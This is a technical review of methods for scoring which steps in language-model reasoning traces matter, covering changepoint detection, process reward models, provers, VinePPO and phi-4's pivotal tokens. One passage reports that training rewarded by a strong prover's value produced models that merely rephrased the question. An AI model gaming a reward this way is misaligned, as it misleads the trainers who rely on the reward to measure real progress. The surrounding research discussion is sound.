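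Long traces produce more false positives. If a researcher tests each of 300 steps separately at the 5% significance level and none has any effect, about 15 will pass the test by chance. An error in one estimated value also affects two scores, because each value is used to score the steps on either side of it. Suppose the true value is .50 throughout, but one prefix is estimated at .62. The step that ends that prefix then gets +.12 and the next step gets −.12, which looks like a useful step followed by a mistake.

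When testing many steps, researchers usually require stronger evidence for each one to reduce false alarms. The common Benjamini–Hochberg correction does this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the steps that pass. Du and colleagues show that it removes the false alarms but also misses most of the real effects.

### Pooling neighbouring prefixes

Du and colleagues instead use the fact that most steps leave the value unchanged. If the value stays level for 25 steps, all 1,250 rollouts from those 25 prefixes estimate the same probability. The task is then to find the points where one level stretch ends and the next begins, which statisticians call *changepoints*.

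In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already applied this idea to single tokens in the much shorter traces of GPT-3.5. At each token, they took up to ten likely alternatives and sampled 30 continuations from each. In one trace, the correct answer, an actress, was the most likely until the model gave the wrong name in its first reasoning step. Nearly all the probability then moved to that name. Their detection method measures how far the current answer distribution is from the one at the start, so, like the KL-divergence, it uses no target answer.

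Du and colleagues run their procedure once for each target answer. Here is how it works on an invented stretch of ten prefixes with 50 rollouts each. The numbers of rollouts that reach the target answer are

24, 27, 25, 23, 26, 34, 36, 35, 37, 33.

The largest rise between neighbours is from 26 to 34 (.52 to .68). That is about 1.6 standard errors, so a separate test of that step would not show a statistically significant effect.

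The procedure begins by dividing the series into segments. A segment with $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts has a cost that measures how badly a single fixed probability fits it. With $\hat p=K/N$, the cost is

$$C=-\big[K\ln\hat p+(N-K)\ln(1-\hat p)\big]$$

As one segment, the example has 300 successes in 500 rollouts and a cost of about 336.5. Splitting it in the middle gives 125 successes in 250 rollouts and 175 in 250, with a total cost of about 326.0. A split always lowers the cost a little, even when there is only noise, so PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) adds a fixed penalty for each boundary and finds the division with the lowest total. With a penalty of 6, it keeps this boundary because the split lowers the cost by 10.5.

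Du and colleagues set the penalty by simulation. For each model and set of problems, they generated 1,000 series in which the true value never changes and chose the smallest penalty that produced boundaries in at most 2% of them. Longer series need a higher penalty because they offer more chances for a false boundary. The penalty was 5 for traces of 11 to 15 steps and 8 for thinking-mode traces of about 300 steps.

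A boundary can mark a small change in value, so the next stage computes the probability that the jump is larger than .1. It first treats every possible value on each side of the boundary as equally likely, then updates on the pooled counts. In the example, the jump is about .20, with an uncertainty of about .04, so the probability that it exceeds .1 is about 99%, above the required 95%. Across the real traces, PELT found 17,310 boundaries for the own-answer score, and 10,061 of them met the 95% requirement.

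Finally, the jump must belong to a single step. The procedure moves the boundary left and right and recalculates the cost. If the cost at another position is within 2 units of the best, the procedure discards the boundary. In the example, moving the boundary one step in either direction raises the cost by more than 2.7, so the step between the fifth and sixth prefixes counts as consequential, with a score of about +.20.

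This last requirement removed about a quarter of the remaining boundaries and left 7,563 consequential steps. About 2,500 changes in the own-answer value were therefore almost certainly larger than .1 but could not be tied to one step, so the value may have changed even in a trace without a consequential step. For the correct-answer score, 3,600 of 10,369 boundaries met all the conditions.

### How well the procedure works

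Du and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated series with known true values and compared it with testing each step separately. To make the comparison fair, they also required the separate tests to show an effect larger than .1. The last three columns give the chance of labelling exactly the right step for jumps of three sizes, and the ranges cover four combinations of model and mode.

| Method | Flat series with a false label | Jump of .15 | Jump of .20 | Jump of .30 |
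|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint procedure | 0.01–0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |
| Separate test of each step | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
| Separate tests with correction | up to 0.2% | up to 1.3% | up to 4.8% | up to 33% |

The procedure almost never labels a step consequential when it isn't, but it misses about half of the jumps of .15. The counts Du and colleagues report are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for effects not far above .1. Most of the steps it labels have large effects, with a median of about .31.

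Nobody knows the true values on real traces, so Du and colleagues checked whether the labels replicated. They randomly split the 50 rollouts at each prefix into two halves, chose the consequential steps from one half, and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the changepoint labels replicated, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps chosen using the separate tests. Effects at the changepoint steps were 93% to 98% as large on the second half as on the first, while those from the separate tests shrank to between 15% and 59%. A researcher who lists the steps with the largest estimated scores should expect similarly poor replication, because those scores are large partly by luck.

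This is strong evidence that the labels do not come from sampling noise, but weaker evidence that they mark the right steps, because both halves rely on the assumption that the value moves in jumps. If the value climbs gradually instead, both halves will still show a lower level before the labelled step and a higher one after it, so the label will probably pass.

The procedure fails mainly on gradual climbs. In simulations where the value rose steadily, it labelled a single step as consequential in 81% of series when the climb took five steps and in 67% when it took ten. Du and colleagues found signs of such climbs in 4% to 13% of real series for the own-answer score and 2% to 6% for the correct-answer score. For the own-answer score, they were most common in thinking mode, where traces are longest. The assumption is also only approximately true elsewhere. A test for a steady trend inside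 the segments was positive for 11% to 15% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The procedure can also make the opposite error and miss a brief change. Every segment must contain at least two prefixes, so the procedure never labels a spike in which one step raises the value and the next lowers it again. Such spikes seem to be rare, and Du and colleagues put their number at less than 0.5% of the number of consequential steps. When a change lasts three to five steps, the procedure nearly always labels both its beginning and its end.

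Pooling can also give the wrong size for an effect when the value keeps changing. In the invented triangle trace, the probability of the model's wrong answer goes from .20 to .30, rises to .80 at the slip about the hypotenuse, then falls to .50 and .30. With 50 rollouts at each of these five prefixes, and assuming exact estimates, the procedure places one boundary, at the slip. It compares the average before the slip, .25, with the average from the slip onward, .53, and estimates a jump of about .28, although the step's true score is +.50. It doesn't label the two steps that undid the slip, which have scores of −.30 and −.20. The procedure suits long traces in which the value stays level for long stretches, and it measures lasting changes better than temporary ones.

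### The cost of scoring one trace

A trace of 300 steps has 300 prefixes to measure, one before each step. The value after the last step needs no rollouts because the trace already contains its answer. At 50 rollouts per prefix, scoring the trace takes 15,000 rollouts. The average rollout is about half a trace long, so together they contain as much text as 7,500 full traces, or about 90 million tokens if a step averages 40 tokens. Without pooling, detecting an effect of .10 takes 392 rollouts per prefix, or about 118,000 in total. Fifty forced answers at every prefix, at no more than 64 tokens each, would take less than a million tokens.

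Both scores can be computed from the same rollouts, so adding the second takes almost no extra compute. Generating the rollouts takes so much compute that studies cover few traces. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per trace even for short answers, and limited themselves to 30 questions for each kind of task.

Measuring fewer prefixes reduces the number of rollouts needed. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* forces answers at about 30 evenly spaced points for some traces. With 50 rollouts at each point, a 300-step trace would need only 1,500 rollouts, but a researcher could locate a change only to within ten steps and would miss any rise and fall between measured points.

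## What did the two scores show when applied to the same traces?

Du and colleagues computed both scores from the same rollouts, on traces from three open models in the Qwen3 family. The models have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually written 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems at several levels. The other four come from two American competitions, the AMC (AMC 23) and the harder AIME (AIME 24, 25 and 26).

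Each model wrote ten traces per problem with thinking mode off, or 1,800 in all. The 1.7B model also wrote ten per problem with thinking mode on, but only for AIME 24, AIME 25 and GSM8K. To save compute, the researchers dropped the thinking traces with more than 600 steps, which left 731 of 900. The dropped traces probably came mostly from hard problems, so the thinking results lean towards problems the model found easier.

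### How many steps were consequential

The table gives the number of steps that the changepoint procedure labelled consequential for each target.

| Model | Traces | Correct answer as target | Model's own answer as target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1,800 | 800 | 2,425 | 1,625 |
| 4B | 1,800 | 1,614 | 2,435 | 821 |
| 8B | 1,800 | 900 | 2,021 | 1,121 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 731 | 304 | 617 | 313 |

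(These counts use a single changepoint penalty for all benchmarks, so their totals differ slightly from the 3,600 and 7,563 in the previous section.)

The two scores are identical on correct traces, so the whole difference between them comes from wrong ones. For the 1.7B model without thinking, at least 67% of the steps that were consequential for its own answer (1,625 of 2,425) must be in wrong traces. The minimum is 34% for the 4B model, 55% for the 8B model and 51% with thinking. The true shares are higher if wrong traces also contain steps that were consequential for the correct answer.

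In a wrong trace on a hard problem, the probability of the correct answer may stay low throughout, while the probability of the model's own answer still has to rise to 1. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so each problem has 999 possible wrong answers. Suppose a model is counting seating arrangements, and its chance of reaching the right count stays at 2%. If it decides to count rotations of the same arrangement separately, the probability of one particular wrong count might rise from 15% to 80%. That step explains the model's answer but has almost no effect on its chance of being correct.

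The rates per step fit this explanation. In Du and colleagues' test data, 1.7% to 2.0% of the steps in the 1.7B model's correct traces were consequential for the correct answer, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% in its wrong traces. For the model's own answer, the rate over all traces was 1.8% to 2.3%, so the rate in wrong traces must also have been roughly 2%. Steps in wrong traces therefore settled the model's answer about as often as steps in correct ones, but rarely changed the chance of a correct answer.

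The 4B model has about twice as many consequential steps for the correct answer as either the smaller or the larger model. Du and colleagues do not explain this. There may have been more problems that the 4B model solved only some of the time, and the correct-answer score can change most on those problems. The counts do not rise or fall steadily with model size.

### Which types of step were consequential

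GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, sorted the steps into the eight types that Bogdan and colleagues used, plus one for formatting marks. Du and colleagues then calculated what share of each type was consequential for the model's own answer.

In correct traces with thinking mode off, uncertainty management (doubts and changes of course) and self-checking were the types of step most often consequential. The 1.7B model writes few such steps in this mode, so its figures are imprecise, but both types also ranked highest for the 4B and 8B models in the average over all six benchmarks. With thinking mode on, computation and uncertainty management were most often consequential in correct traces. Uncertainty management ranked first on both AIME sets, and computation ranked first on GSM8K.

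In wrong traces, statements of the final answer led in both modes, though with thinking on several other types also contributed.

The results for correct traces hold for both scores, but those for wrong traces hold only for the own-answer score. A consequential step can raise or lower the value, so the high share of consequential steps among doubts shows that doubts often matter, but not that they usually help. Looking only at correct traces also over-represents helpful doubts.

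Du and colleagues suggest that the model without thinking often invents a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. The changepoint procedure leaves out measurements from the step that gives the final answer onward, so the steps behind this suggestion are presumably announcements made before the formatted last line, such as "so the total must be 112". A jump at such a step could mean that the model invented the answer or that it chose between two candidates it had worked out earlier, and the step types alone cannot show which. If the announced answer had a probability of 5% before the step, with the rest spread over dozens of others, invention is the better description. If it had 45% and a single rival also had 45%, the earlier reasoning had already largely narrowed the answer to two candidates.

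A trace can also end in a correct answer that its reasoning doesn't support. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the correct answer from 128 rollouts at each point of a trace. In some correct traces on AIME 2024, this probability stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. This happened in 20% of the traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, but in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers attribute nearly all these late jumps to guessing, which is sometimes explicit in the text.

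### Easy and hard benchmarks

Nearly all AIME traces contained at least one step that was consequential for the model's own answer. A smaller share of traces did on GSM8K and MATH500, where the models were more accurate. Du and colleagues expected this because answers to easy problems are more predictable. They also note that the older benchmarks may have been in the models' training data.

Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the changepoint procedure has few prefixes to pool in a short trace. With a penalty of 6, the procedure detects a jump of .10 in 96% of simulated series with 25 prefixes on each side of the jump, but in only 54% of those with ten on each side. A typical GSM8K trace without thinking has 11 to 15 steps, so the procedure probably misses more small effects there than on AIME.

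In thinking mode, most of the consequential steps on GSM8K were in wrong traces. This fits the way own-answer scores add up. Their total is very small when the model gives its usual answer and nearly 1 when it gives a rare one. The model rarely gets an easy problem wrong, so when it does, the total is high, and the individual scores show which steps led to the wrong answer.

*Reasoning Theater* reports a similar effect of difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with many questions that mainly test recall, probes of the models' internal activity could identify the final answer much earlier than a monitor reading the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models showed more signs of genuine reasoning. The models changed course almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, which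 supports the finding that expressions of doubt often accompany real changes. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that how much of a trace came after the answer had settled depended more on the model family than on difficulty.

### Six patterns of change

Du and colleagues also sorted whole traces by how the value changed. A value again counts as high if it is at least .64 of the 50 rollouts. The total climb is the highest value in the trace minus the lowest.

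| Pattern | Definition |
|---|---|
| High throughout | Every value is high. |
| Gradual climb | The value is high at the end but not at the start, and no single step gains half of the total climb. |
| Sudden climb | The value is high at the end but not at the start, and one step gains at least half of the total climb. |
| Dip and recover | The value is high at the start and the end, but not all the way through. |
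| Reached high but ends low | The value is high at some point, but not at the end. |
| Never high | No value is high. |

A trace can have a different pattern for each target. In the invented triangle trace, the score for the correct answer is never high, but the score for the model's own answer shows a sudden climb, with .70 of the total .80 increase coming from the last step.

With the correct answer as the target, the share of traces that were high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when the 1.7B model used thinking mode. Without thinking, the share rose from 25% for the 1.7B model to 39% for the 8B model. In both comparisons, the share of traces that were never high fell by almost as much. The dropped long traces cannot explain the effect of thinking, because even if none of them would have been high throughout, the share among all 900 traces would still be about half.

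Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and size improve accuracy by raising the chance of success at the start, not by producing more traces that recover partway. The shares show that climbs became no more common overall, but they are net figures. Suppose that in every 100 traces, 15 changed from never high to a climb and 15 from a climb to high throughout. The share of climbs would stay the same, even though success on some problems that the smaller model almost always failed would now depend on a discovery partway through the trace. Ruling this out would require following the same problems from one model to the next.

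For wrong traces, the researchers repeated the analysis with the model's own wrong answer as the target:

| Pattern | Thinking off (three sizes) | Thinking on (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |

The wrong answer was therefore seldom likely from the start. When a wrong answer has a high value at the start, the model would give it on most attempts at that problem. Without thinking, such consistent mistakes were rare, and another attempt would often have ended in a different answer. With thinking, the wrong answer was likely from beginning to end in about one wrong trace in eight.

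Thinking mode also seems to change how the model arrives at a wrong answer, from mostly sudden to mostly gradual. Trace length may explain part of this, because one step can easily account for half of the climb in a trace of a dozen steps, but this is less likely when the same reasoning covers 300 steps. Dividing every trace into the same number of parts would show how much of the difference remains. A gradual climb also doesn't have to be smooth, since three jumps of .28 with long level stretches between them would count as gradual.

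### Were the problems solved before the reasoning began?

Du and colleagues describe the problems with high starting values as "effectively solved before the response begins". Success is predictable at that point, but this does not mean that the model already has the answer. The rollouts that measure the starting value include all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high value shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it reasons, but not whether it could do so without reasoning.

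The effect of thinking mode is evidence against the literal reading. The same 1.7B model, with the same parameters, produced both sets of traces, and turning on thinking mode changes how it reasons after reading the problem. The most natural explanation for the rise from 24% to 61% is that the model went on to reason better, not that it knew more answers in advance.

Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about later parts of a trace where the probability of success stays level. A long multiplication may not change that probability because the model can do it reliably, but the model may still need to do it.

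*It's the Problem, Not the Path* varied how much reasoning two small models could do from the start on MATH problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Among problems that Ministral-3 3B did not solve almost at once, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. The prompt was the same each time, so the chance of success at the start depended on how much reasoning the limit allowed. For Gemma-4 E4B, the share stayed at 10% to 12% whatever the limit.

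The same paper gives some support to the view that discoveries partway through a trace are rare. It compares continuing from a prefix with starting over, using the same total number of tokens for both. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a prefix with a large advantage on a problem that the model could not reliably solve by starting over with 4,096 tokens. But continuing did better in all nine of the long-prefix cases where the token counts matched exactly. In most of these long-prefix cases, the model could also succeed from scratch with enough tokens, so the prefix mainly saved it work.

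An answer forced straight after the prompt can show whether a model has an answer before it reasons. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the trace in only 32% of queries, averaged across several kinds of task. The answer almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions. A model can guess one of four options without any working, but it is much less likely to guess an AIME answer. Du and colleagues did not force answers on their problems, so it is unknown how many of the traces that scored high throughout needed their reasoning.

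### Evidence from other models

The comparison covers only small models from one family, and it includes thinking mode only for the smallest. It is also limited to mathematics, apart from a separate experiment on moral judgements. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Other 2026 studies have tracked answer probabilities in different models, but none reports both scores side by side.

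Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied sixteen models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and part of MATH. The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer competing answers, changed their leading answer less often and settled earlier than the average for that task. This fits the finding that better performance goes with higher values from the start. Model size had a weaker and less consistent effect than instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), so the rise from 25% to 39% within Qwen3 may not hold for other families. The study limited each response to 600 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning. On every measure, traces from the same model on the same task differed more than the averages for different models or tasks did.

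On hard problems, the chance of success can rise and fall sharply even within a correct trace. Bachmann and colleagues looked only at correct traces on AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes got wrong. They found very sharp rises in the chance of success in 55% of the traces from Qwen3-0.6B and 36% of those from Qwen3-32B, and very sharp drops in 41% and 18%, respectively. The larger model had fewer of these swings, as one would expect if it more often starts with a high chance of success. The Llama 3.1 family did not follow this pattern, as sharp drops were slightly more common in the 70B model (40%) than in the 8B model (33%).

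The studies' findings appear to differ most on how suddenly models settle on an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that models often did so in a single sentence. In MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in the model's confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In most wrong traces from the Qwen3 model in thinking mode, confidence rose gradually instead. Differences between the studies could explain this contrast. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had made the correct answer much more likely, while the gradual rises were towards wrong answers. They also used forced answers, which can change abruptly when a number appears in the trace, even if rollouts had been moving towards that number for many steps.

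## What do scores against the correct answer measure, and what are they used for?

Researchers who score steps against the correct answer mostly want to make models more accurate. Their main tool has been the *process reward model*, a model trained to score the individual steps of a solution. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution a single score. Developers use process reward models to choose the best of several solutions or to reward good steps during training.

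The first process reward models were trained on steps that people had graded by hand, which is expensive for competition mathematics because the graders need to be skilled. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the graders with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", an idea they took from game-playing programs that evaluate a position by playing the game out from there many times.

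### Hard and soft labels

Two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. A separate "completer" model, Llemma-7B, then continued each solution eight times from the end of every step. This produced labelled steps for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems.

If the $N$ completions after a step end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can get either of two labels:

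$$y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The invented triangle trace shows how the labels can differ. After the slip "The hypotenuse is about 15", the probability of reaching the correct 30 cm was .15. Suppose only one of eight completions recalculates the hypotenuse and reaches 30 cm. The soft label is then 1/8, or .125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a step after which all eight completions succeed.

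The hard label also depends on the number of completions. The table gives the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1.

| Probability of success after the step | 4 completions | 8 completions | 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | 8% | 15% | 73% |
| .15 | 48% | 73% | over 99% |
| .50 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With enough completions, nearly every step that leaves success possible gets a hard label of 1. Guessing makes this worse. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so with eight completions a useless step gets a 1 in 90% of cases.

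Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With more completions, the hard labels agreed less often, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels, because these were simpler to use and produced reward models about as good as those trained on soft labels. Their check used only easy problems and a larger completer than the one that labelled the training data, so the accuracy of the labels on MATH is unknown.

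The reward model trained on these labels was useful both for choosing among solutions and for training. To choose among 256 solutions to a problem, the researchers gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and picked the highest. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this got 44.5% of the MATH500 problems right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. Using the step scores as a reward in training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model. The reward model also did better on MATH than one trained on human labels, but the human-labelled set was a quarter of the size, and its solutions came from GPT-4 rather than from the kind of model under test.

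Du and colleagues describe this potential as mathematically equivalent to advantage, but neither label subtracts the probability of success before the step. The soft label estimates the value after the step, $Q$, whereas the correct-answer score is $Q-V$. In the triangle trace, the later correction has a lower expected soft label than the opening remark about needing all three sides (.45 versus .60), even though it raised the chance of a correct answer by more (.30 versus .10).

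Du and colleagues also object to using a separate model as the completer. Its success rate from a prefix may differ from that of the model that wrote the prefix, so the labels may not show how likely the original model is to reach the correct answer.

### Whether a step is true, promising or helpful

Discussions of step labels often confuse three questions: whether a step is true, whether success is likely after it, and whether the step made success more likely. The table gives invented examples for the triangle problem, with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The second row is for a stronger model than the other three rows.

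| Step | True? | Success before | Success after | Correct-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The question asks for the perimeter." | yes | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| "The hypotenuse is 16." | no | .97 | .95 | −.02 |
| "It must be 13, since 5, 12, 13 is the only right triangle with whole-number sides." | no | .50 | .98 | +.48 |
| "By the law of cosines, c² = 25 + 144 − 120 cos 90°." | yes | .50 | .35 | −.15 |

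The first step is true but useless, because it only repeats the question. The second is false, but the stronger model nearly always corrects the error, so the step gets a soft label of about .95 and almost certainly a hard label of 1. The third gives a correct length for a false reason (3, 4, 5 is another such triangle), and the model is then very likely to finish correctly. The fourth is true, but it leads a weak model to attempt a calculation that it often gets wrong.

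In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team (2025) argue that rollout labels confuse whether a step is correct with whether the solution goes on to reach the correct answer. They therefore add a language model to judge the steps, and keep only the training examples on which the judge and the rollouts agree about where the error is.

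*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a checker that uses no rollouts. It divides a solution into steps, merging any shorter than 12 tokens with a neighbour. A language model then checks each step for errors, given the problem and the earlier and later steps. Such a checker could reject the false claim about whole-number triangles, which rollouts would reward, but it could not tell from the mathematics alone that the law of cosines is a poor choice for this particular model. Estimating from the text how a step will affect a particular model is hard, and Du and colleagues found that critics did even worse at predicting the correct-answer score than the own-answer score.

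How serious the objection is depends on what the label is for. A tool that shows students where a proof goes wrong needs labels that mark whether each step is true. But truth may be the wrong target if the goal is to raise a model's accuracy. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer.

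### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues say that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning its advantage. They show why with *beam search*, in which a program keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and keeps only the most promising results. Suppose a new step lowers one partial solution's value from .60 to .55, while a new step raises another's from .20 to .40. If there is room for only one, a search that ranks by value keeps the first, even though the new step lowered its value. The researchers therefore rank by a weighted sum of value and progress.

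They also argue that the progress should be that of a different model, which they call the *prover*. In reinforcement learning, a model's own progress adds nothing to a reward for correct final answers. That reward already gives a step an expected credit of $Q$. If we add the model's own advantage with a weight of $\alpha$, the credit becomes

$$Q+\alpha(Q-V)=(1+\alpha)Q-\alpha V$$

The term $\alpha V$ is the same for every step the model could write at that point, so its effect on the updates averages to zero. The factor $1+\alpha$ only makes the updates larger.

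A prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so in both cases the scores are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues adjust the strength by letting the prover make $K$ attempts and counting a success if any attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Two invented steps show the effect on the score:

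| Success of one attempt, before and after the step | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 4 attempts | Score with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 → .15 | +.10 | +.29 | +.19 |
| .30 → .50 | +.20 | +.18 | under +.001 |

With four attempts, the score of the step on the harder problem nearly triples, and the score of the one on the easier problem barely changes. With 32 attempts, the prover solves the easier problem almost every time with or without the step, so that step's score falls to almost zero.

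The prover's scores also have to agree roughly with the model's own. Setlur and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training helps more when the prover's scores vary widely across the steps the model might write, and less when those scores conflict strongly with the model's own about which steps are good. A prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps to train.

The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on MATH. In beam search with the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. When they used the three models as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did best with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover rather than itself.

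Running a prover on every new step would take too much compute, so the researchers trained verifiers to predict each step's progress score. Beam search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. It also needed less compute for the same accuracy, though the paper reports the reduction as 1.5 to 5 times in its abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results section. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7%, and the model needed about a sixth of the training samples to reach a given accuracy. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

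When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by their value, measured as a strong prover's probability of success, training produced models that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question as easily as from real progress, so both get a high reward. A progress score gives no reward for rephrasing.

However, a prover's score is a poor guide to what happened in a particular trace. It measures how much the step would have helped the prover, which the researchers choose because it responds differently from the model that wrote the step. Finding out which step led that model to the correct answer requires rollouts from the model itself.

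### Rollouts from the model in training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own rollouts during training. It starts from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the value network, to predict the probability of success from each prefix. PPO uses these predictions to assign credit to each token. Simpler methods such as GRPO drop the value network and give every token in a solution the same credit.

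VinePPO estimates values from sampled rollouts instead of using a value network. At the end of each step in a training solution, the model samples nine rollouts, and the share that reaches the correct answer is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The model isn't trained directly on the text of the rollouts, which are used only to estimate values.

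To compare the two kinds of estimate, the researchers measured values more accurately with 256 rollouts per prefix. They took five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method ranked the best one first. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance (one in five), while the nine rollouts found the best step much more often. A standard check had missed this problem because the value network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which would normally count as well trained. A network can reach that level by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't compare two steps on the same problem.

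Most steps had little or no advantage, in line with the rarity of consequential steps in the data of Du and colleagues.

The researchers trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO and the methods without a value network in every combination of model and dataset, with larger gaps on the harder MATH problems. The rollouts made each training iteration up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to two times slower for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and about two thirds of the time for the larger one.

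These gains are compatible with the argument that a model's own advantage adds nothing to outcome rewards. That argument is about the average direction of the updates when the scores are exact. In practice, training uses noisy estimates of each step's credit, which VinePPO improves. Accuracy also rose as the number of rollouts increased from one to three and then to nine.

Nine rollouts are enough for training, because the errors average out over thousands of updates, but too few to explain a single trace, because the score of one step can have a standard error of about 0.24.

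Kazemnejad and colleagues also limited solutions to 1,024 tokens. A thinking-mode trace with 300 steps would need about 2,700 rollouts, each much longer, so their time savings may not hold for long reasoning.

### Searching for pivotal tokens

Microsoft applied the same kind of score to single tokens when it trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls a token *pivotal* if it sharply changes the probability of a correct answer.

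One example is a MATH problem that GPT-4o initially had a .31 probability of solving. The developers sampled 529 continuations after each token. At one point the model wrote "negative", although it was about twice as likely to write "product", and success became probable. Soon afterwards it wrote "(a", which had a probability of only .12, and the chance of success dropped again. The solution still reached the correct answer, so a training method that rewards every token in a correct solution would have strongly reinforced "(a", even though that token made success less likely.

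Measuring the probability after every token takes a lot of compute, so the developers search for large changes instead:

1. Estimate the probability of success before and after a stretch of text.
2. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, discard the stretch.
3. Otherwise split it in two and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. When a stretch is down to a single token and the change is still large, keep the token as pivotal.

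The search can miss changes that cancel each other out. In the triangle trace, the probability of a correct answer was .50 before the first step and .45 after the third. A search with a threshold of .20 that compared these two points would stop there, because they differ by only .05. It would miss both the slip that lowered the probability by .45 and the correction that raised it by .30. According to the report, the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

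Each pivotal token becomes a training example with the text before it, a next token that raises the probability of success and one that lowers it. Phi-4 then learned to prefer the better token through DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The developers used only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones.

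The pivotal tokens often did not involve mistakes. In one example, phi-4 could clear the fractions in an equation either by multiplying both sides by each denominator or by cross-multiplying. It succeeded more often with cross-multiplication, but both methods are valid, so a human grader labeling steps as correct or incorrect would have given them the same label.

Before the pivotal-token training, phi-4 scored 77.1% on MATH and 47.3% on the GPQA science questions. Afterwards it scored 80.5% and 53.6%, but its accuracy in following instructions fell from 66.2% to 63.0%. A second round of DPO used complete responses judged by GPT-4o. That round alone gave 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA, and both rounds together gave 80.4% and 56.1%. The improvement on MATH therefore seems to come almost entirely from the pivotal-token round. But the two rounds used different questions and amounts of data,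 so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from singling out individual tokens.

### Information gained about the correct answer

All these scores subtract one probability from another, which makes progress on very hard problems look small. If a step raises the chance of success from .02 to .04, the advantage is only .02, although the step has doubled the chance. The alternative is to take the logarithm of the ratio:

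$$\log_2\frac{Q}{V}=\log_2 Q-\log_2 V$$

A step's *information gain* towards the correct answer is measured in bits. A step that doubles the chance of success gains one bit, whether the chance rises from .02 to .04 or from .50 to 1. Over a correct trace, the gains add up to $-\log_2 V_0$, where $V_0$ is the chance of success at the start. The total is 5.6 bits if the model started at .02, but only .07 bits if it started at .95.

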